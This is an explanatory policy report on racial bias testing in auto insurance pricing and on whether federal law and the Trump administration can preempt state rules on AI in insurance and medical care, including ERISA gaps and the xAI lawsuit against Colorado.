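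DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* covers policies for one driver and one car from 2019 to 2021. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, compared with $705 for white drivers. For 237,595 of the policies, the department could also compare premiums with claims.

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average claims paid | Claims per dollar of premium |
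|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

In this smaller set of policies, Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers, but their claims cost $355 more. As a group, they were not overcharged under the actuarial test. Individual drivers might still have been, since a careful driver with poor credit pays more even if she never has an accident.

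The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) called for changes in the District's insurance market. DISB also considers the racial premium gap a problem despite the claims data, because it cares why prices differ as well as whether the difference is accurate. It adjusted premiums only for factors that had a "rational explanation" an ordinary customer could understand, such as driving record, or that it did not expect to correlate strongly with race. Those adjustments reduced the gap between Black and white drivers from $325 to $271.

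DISB had no data on credit scores or homeownership discounts, which many insurers use and which probably explain some of the remaining $271, so that figure does not measure overcharging. DISB argues that such factors have no rational connection to accidents, but an insurance trade group told Congress that its studies link credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. DISB would accept braking itself as an explanation, but it would want an insurer using a proxy for braking to show that the proxy's value in predicting claims outweighed its correlation with race.

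None of the insurers indicated that they had checked whether their rating factors correlated with race before using them. This is a good reason to require testing.

Human insurance agents may already help some customers. Quotes from agents were lower on average than quotes from other sources and showed a smaller racial gap, but Black customers were less likely to use an agent. Some people told DISB that agents might be finding discounts for their customers, though people who use agents may also cost less to insure. If agents do find discounts, helping customers apply could do more for them than having an employee approve the price.

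### How researchers estimate race

Insurers generally don't ask for customers' race, so DISB had to estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). An older version without first names uses this formula:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 60 percent of people with a driver's surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and the driver's neighborhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, which gives a 27 percent chance that the driver is Black. A researcher who assigns each driver the most likely race would label this driver white.

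*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared these labels with the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The method labeled nearly a third of Black voters as white, and more than a fifth of the people it labeled Black were white.

Random labeling errors make a gap look smaller. In the example with two groups, suppose 20 percent of the drivers labeled B belong to group A and 10 percent of those labeled A belong to group B. The measured averages would be about $679 and $641, a gap of $38 instead of the true $54.

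The errors were related to local insurance prices, however. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. Errors unrelated to price would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels produced a gap of $3.42. The method makes more errors in places where one race predominates. For example, it may label a Black driver in a mostly white suburb as white, which leaves the group labeled Black with a larger share of people from neighborhoods where insurance costs more.

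Because these prices were ZIP code averages, location mattered more than it would in real premiums. Even so, a regulator who finds a gap using estimated race can't assume that the true gap is larger or smaller. The American Academy of Actuaries also warned Colorado's regulator that insurers could get different answers by making different technical choices, such as which census data to use.

Tests would be more reliable if they used customers' self-reported race. But insurers may face legal limits on collecting it, and customers may fear how a company would use it. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the information and run the tests without showing insurers anyone's race.

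### Colorado's missing results

Colorado has no required test results to publish, although it was supposed to produce some of the best evidence on this question. Its regulation requires insurers to describe their tests for unfair discrimination in annual reports. In 2024, life insurers asked what to report because the state had not yet adopted rules on how to test, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*.

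The state responded by waiving that part of the report. It reissued the waiver on June 10, 2026, and it now covers life, auto and health insurers until the testing rules are final, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after legislators passed the law, customers still can't see whether it has reduced any gaps. Insurers may be running tests privately, but each can choose its own method.

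Other states could run into similar problems. Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing, which Rodriguez reported in December, would reveal disparate impact only if insurers had to compare groups. An insurer could check its model's accuracy every month without making that comparison. Louisiana's bill would create a public registry of insurers' audit certifications and let the commissioner publish combined findings, according to Louisiana House Legislative Services' *HB 880* (2026). A certification would show that an insurer had completed an audit, but might not show the size of any gap the auditor found.

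Customers can sometimes compare how an insurer handles claims, though they can't see each other's premiums. Cole and colleagues describe a lawsuit accusing State Farm of using algorithms that treated Black homeowners' claims differently. The case included a comparison with a white neighbor whose roof had similar damage.

### The cost of removing accurate variables

Insurers argue that banning a variable that predicts claims forces low-risk customers to pay for high-risk ones. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association said credit scores "reduce subsidization of bad risks by good ones", according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007).

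Suppose the two groups in the example are the same size, flagged drivers really do cost 30 percent more to insure, and the state bans the flag. The insurer needs the same total revenue, so it charges everyone $663.

| | Premium with the flag | Premium without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers without the flag | $600 | $663 | +$63 |
| Drivers with the flag | $780 | $663 | −$117 |
| Group A average | $636 | $663 | +$27 |
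| Group B average | $690 | $663 | −$27 |

The ban closes the gap between the groups, but half of group B's drivers, the low-risk members of the group it is meant to help, each pay $63 more. The flagged drivers in group A each save $117. If flagged drivers cost no more to insure than anyone else, the same price changes would correct an overcharge.

The FTC's results support the insurers' argument about who pays more, but the average effect on white drivers appears small. Using credit scores lowered their predicted costs by 1.6 percent on average, or about $16 on a $1,000 premium if prices follow predicted costs. Drivers with excellent credit would lose more than that from a ban on credit scores. The agency said it had little hard data on how large the benefits of using scores are. A better test would track the same drivers' premiums before and after a state banned a variable.

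Companies may also respond to fairness rules in ways that make the rules less effective. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accurate models when they expect to have to equalize outcomes. Other research they cite found that an insurer can remove bias from its cost estimates and still charge unfair prices, because price optimization can change the final price. To catch this, regulators need to test the premiums customers pay as well as the model that predicts their claims.

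### When a model predicts the wrong thing

A model can also be biased because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. In a well-known example from health care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that helped a hospital system choose patients for extra care. The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

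The cost predictions were reasonably accurate for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

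Cost is a more sensible target for insurance pricing, because premiums have to cover claims. But claims and driving records reflect more than how well someone drives. DISB points out that wealthier drivers can more easily pay for minor damage themselves. A driver who pays for a $700 dent without filing a claim costs the insurer less, so a lower premium for him can pass the actuarial test even if he drives no better than his neighbor. DISB also notes that Black and Hispanic drivers' higher rates of infractions may partly reflect how police enforce traffic laws.

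The same problem could affect decisions about medical care. Suppose insurers had cut short some of the nursing facility stays in the data behind a program like nH Predict. The program could predict the length of those stays perfectly and still lead insurers to send new patients home too early. To catch the error, an auditor would have to check how well the patients recovered.

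## May states make these rules, and whom do they reach?

A state can require insurers to test their prices or have clinicians review denials only if federal law allows it. Federal law gives states wide authority over insurance but exempts employer health plans covering roughly 100 million people from state laws on coverage denials. The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws much further but has not yet persuaded Congress to do so.

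### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

A federal law normally overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Insurance is an exception. In 1944, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that Congress could regulate insurance as interstate commerce, which cast doubt on many state insurance laws. Congress responded a year later with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance."

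If Congress barred states from regulating automated decisions but did not mention insurance, a bank could use the law to challenge a state's rules on automated lending. A car insurer would probably lose a similar challenge to Colorado's testing rules. Congress could remove this protection for state insurance rules by naming insurance in the bill.

The act does not protect state laws on AI therapy or prescribing, because they regulate medical practice rather than insurance. It protects state insurance laws mainly from federal statutes and much less from the Constitution. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that an Alabama tax favoring local insurers violated the Equal Protection Clause, even though Congress had left insurance to the states.

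### Employer health plans

ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, generally overrides state laws that "relate to" a private employer's benefit plan. Congress made an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, so if Kolb's employer buys a policy, the insurer has to follow the state's rules on AI denials. But Congress barred states from treating the plan itself as an insurer, so the exception does not apply if the employer pays claims from its own funds.

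Two neighbors in Iowa could therefore have cards from the same insurer but different rights. One might work for a bakery that buys insurance, and the other for a supermarket chain that pays its employees' medical claims itself and hires the insurer to process them. If the same software recommends denying each of them an MRI, Iowa's law protects the bakery employee but probably not the supermarket employee, who may not know that her plan is different.

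About 154 million people under 65 have employer coverage. Recent employer surveys suggest that two-thirds of them are in self-insured plans, which would mean that state coverage laws miss about 100 million people. The number excluded because of ERISA is slightly lower, since ERISA does not cover state and local government plans and so did not block Connecticut's AI rules for its own employees. Medicare's nearly 70 million members also depend mainly on federal rules, so state laws probably miss about half of the population.

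States may not even be able to count AI denials in self-insured plans. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that Vermont could not make such plans report their claims data. Washington State's new annual figures on AI-assisted denials will probably omit self-insured plans for the same reason.

People in these plans have some federal protection. KFF notes that anyone with private coverage can appeal a denial to an independent reviewer, and that employers must monitor their vendors and act in enrollees' best interest. But no enrollee has yet won a case against an employer for breaching that duty in a health plan. An insurer might apply one state's AI rules to all its members because running two review systems costs more, but only Congress or the Labor Department could require this for self-insured plans.

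Licensing laws do not have this gap. An Illinois therapist may not let a chatbot treat a client, whoever pays for the session.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The same month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

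Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, Levy reports.

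In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, prevent fraud or protect consumers. The framework does not mention health coverage, and it is unclear how it would apply to Iowa's law on AI denials. Iowa could argue that its law protects consumers. An insurer could reply that the law is specific to AI and that, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes, states should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI under the framework. Arizona's law might be safer from preemption because it covers recommendations from people as well as from software.

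Representatives Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan proposed a further change in November.

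| Version | What states could not do | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Regulate the development of AI models | Regulate how companies offer, deploy and use AI |
| July bill | Impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the state's own purchases |
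| November proposal | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Keep rules more protective than the federal ones |

None of the three appears to threaten most state rules on insurance and medical AI, which apply to insurers, clinicians and companies offering AI to patients. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the June draft would preserve state laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products, so Nevada's ban on offering AI therapy would probably have remained in force.

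According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the July bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or similar crime, or an AI that escapes control. A wrongful denial or a bad prescription would not meet this definition.

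Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the July bill's wording could let courts apply its limits to state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. If a state required an outside audit of a medical chatbot, for example, the developer might argue that the federal law had taken over AI auditing. The group also objected that the limits on states would take effect immediately, while the private companies meant to check developers' safety work would take years to establish.

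### What the president can do without Congress

The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but an executive order is not a statute. It directs how federal officials use powers they already have. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

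Federal agencies can override state law through regulation only if Congress has given them the power. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that described laws like Colorado's 2024 AI act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. A policy statement gives the agency's view of the law, which judges do not have to accept. Colorado had also already repealed its act, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC's theory is especially weak for insurance, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act applies the FTC's main statute to insurance only to the extent that states do not regulate it.

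The administration can still put pressure on states through lawsuits. To win a case, the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, not just that it is "onerous". But even a weak lawsuit costs a state money to defend and may make other legislatures more cautious. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images.

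The threat of losing grants may influence states more. Under the executive order, states could lose the broadband money they have left after paying to build networks. Suppose a state expects $200 million of it. Its governor might veto an AI bill that would help a few thousand patients a year, even if she thought the threat was illegal, because a lawsuit to recover the money could take years. The state could argue in that lawsuit that Congress controls federal spending and never authorized the condition.

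In June, the White House gave no indication that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law, according to Levy. The administration has put political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Legislators still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and at least seven states, including Utah, passed laws on AI in health insurance after Trump signed the order.

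### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The first major test of the administration's legal arguments concerns Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force it to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

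The federal government joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated equal protection. In its view, a company that must prevent unintended disparities will monitor its results by race and adjust its AI until the disparities disappear, and this effectively treats people differently because of race. The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the law's exemption for promoting diversity.

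Colorado could answer that a company can measure a disparity without using anyone's race to make decisions. If an insurer finds that credit scores predict claims only because they stand in for race, it can replace them with better data on dangerous roads. The federal argument is stronger if the company can eliminate the disparity only by charging people of different races different prices for the same risk.

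No court has decided which side is right. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, suspended enforcement of the 2024 law and of any replacement passed in the same session, including the law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state and the federal government requested the suspension, and xAI did not oppose it. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the state may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the court ruled on March 1, for example, the state could pursue only violations that occurred after March 15. As written, the order protects every company, not just xAI.

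The rules were still in draft in late October. Weiser's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a firmer promise and asked that the rules not apply for at least twelve months after publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). By mid-November, xAI had not asked for an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

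xAI may have to change its case, because the new law no longer contains the duty it challenged. But an insurer could make the equal protection argument against Colorado's 2021 insurance law or New York's guidance, both of which still address unequal effects on protected groups. The McCarran-Ferguson Act would not block that argument. State laws that require a clinician to review denials are in less danger, since they do not generally ask anyone to compare racial groups.

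### One national standard or many state rules

A national standard would be simpler for companies that operate in many states. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, praised the June draft for this reason (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). A national standard could also be simpler for patients, who would not need to know which state regulates their plan or whether their employer pays claims itself.

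Supporters of human review have their own reason to want a federal law, since Congress could protect the 100 million people state laws cannot reach. But neither the June draft nor the July bill includes a rule on coverage denials. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticized the June draft for not addressing algorithmic discrimination or consumer fraud. It also objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass AI protections.

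State rules already exist, and they let researchers compare different approaches. Texas forbids software to make any part of a denial, while Nebraska lets software contribute. If both states counted denials and checked a random sample for mistakes, researchers could see whether the stricter rule reduced wrongful denials or mainly slowed decisions. Few states collect such data, so the comparison is still mostly hypothetical. State experiments also limit the damage from a bad idea. If Utah's prescribing rules prove unsafe, only patients in Utah will have been exposed to them.

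Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as Trahan proposed for the most advanced AI. A minimum is harder to apply when a state's method differs from the federal one. Suppose Congress required a physician to sign every medical denial, and one state instead let software issue denials if audits showed that fewer than 1 percent were wrong. Many doctors would call the state's rule weaker, but someone who thinks reviewers rarely catch errors might call it more protective. Congress would have to specify who decides whether the state's rule meets the minimum.

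Politicians do not divide neatly by party on these questions. Members of both parties criticized Trump's order, and key Democrats and Republicans attacked the June draft, according to Levy. Florida's Republican governor has proposed limits on AI in insurance claims, while Colorado's Democratic governor signed the bill that weakened his state's AI law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). To pass a national standard, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
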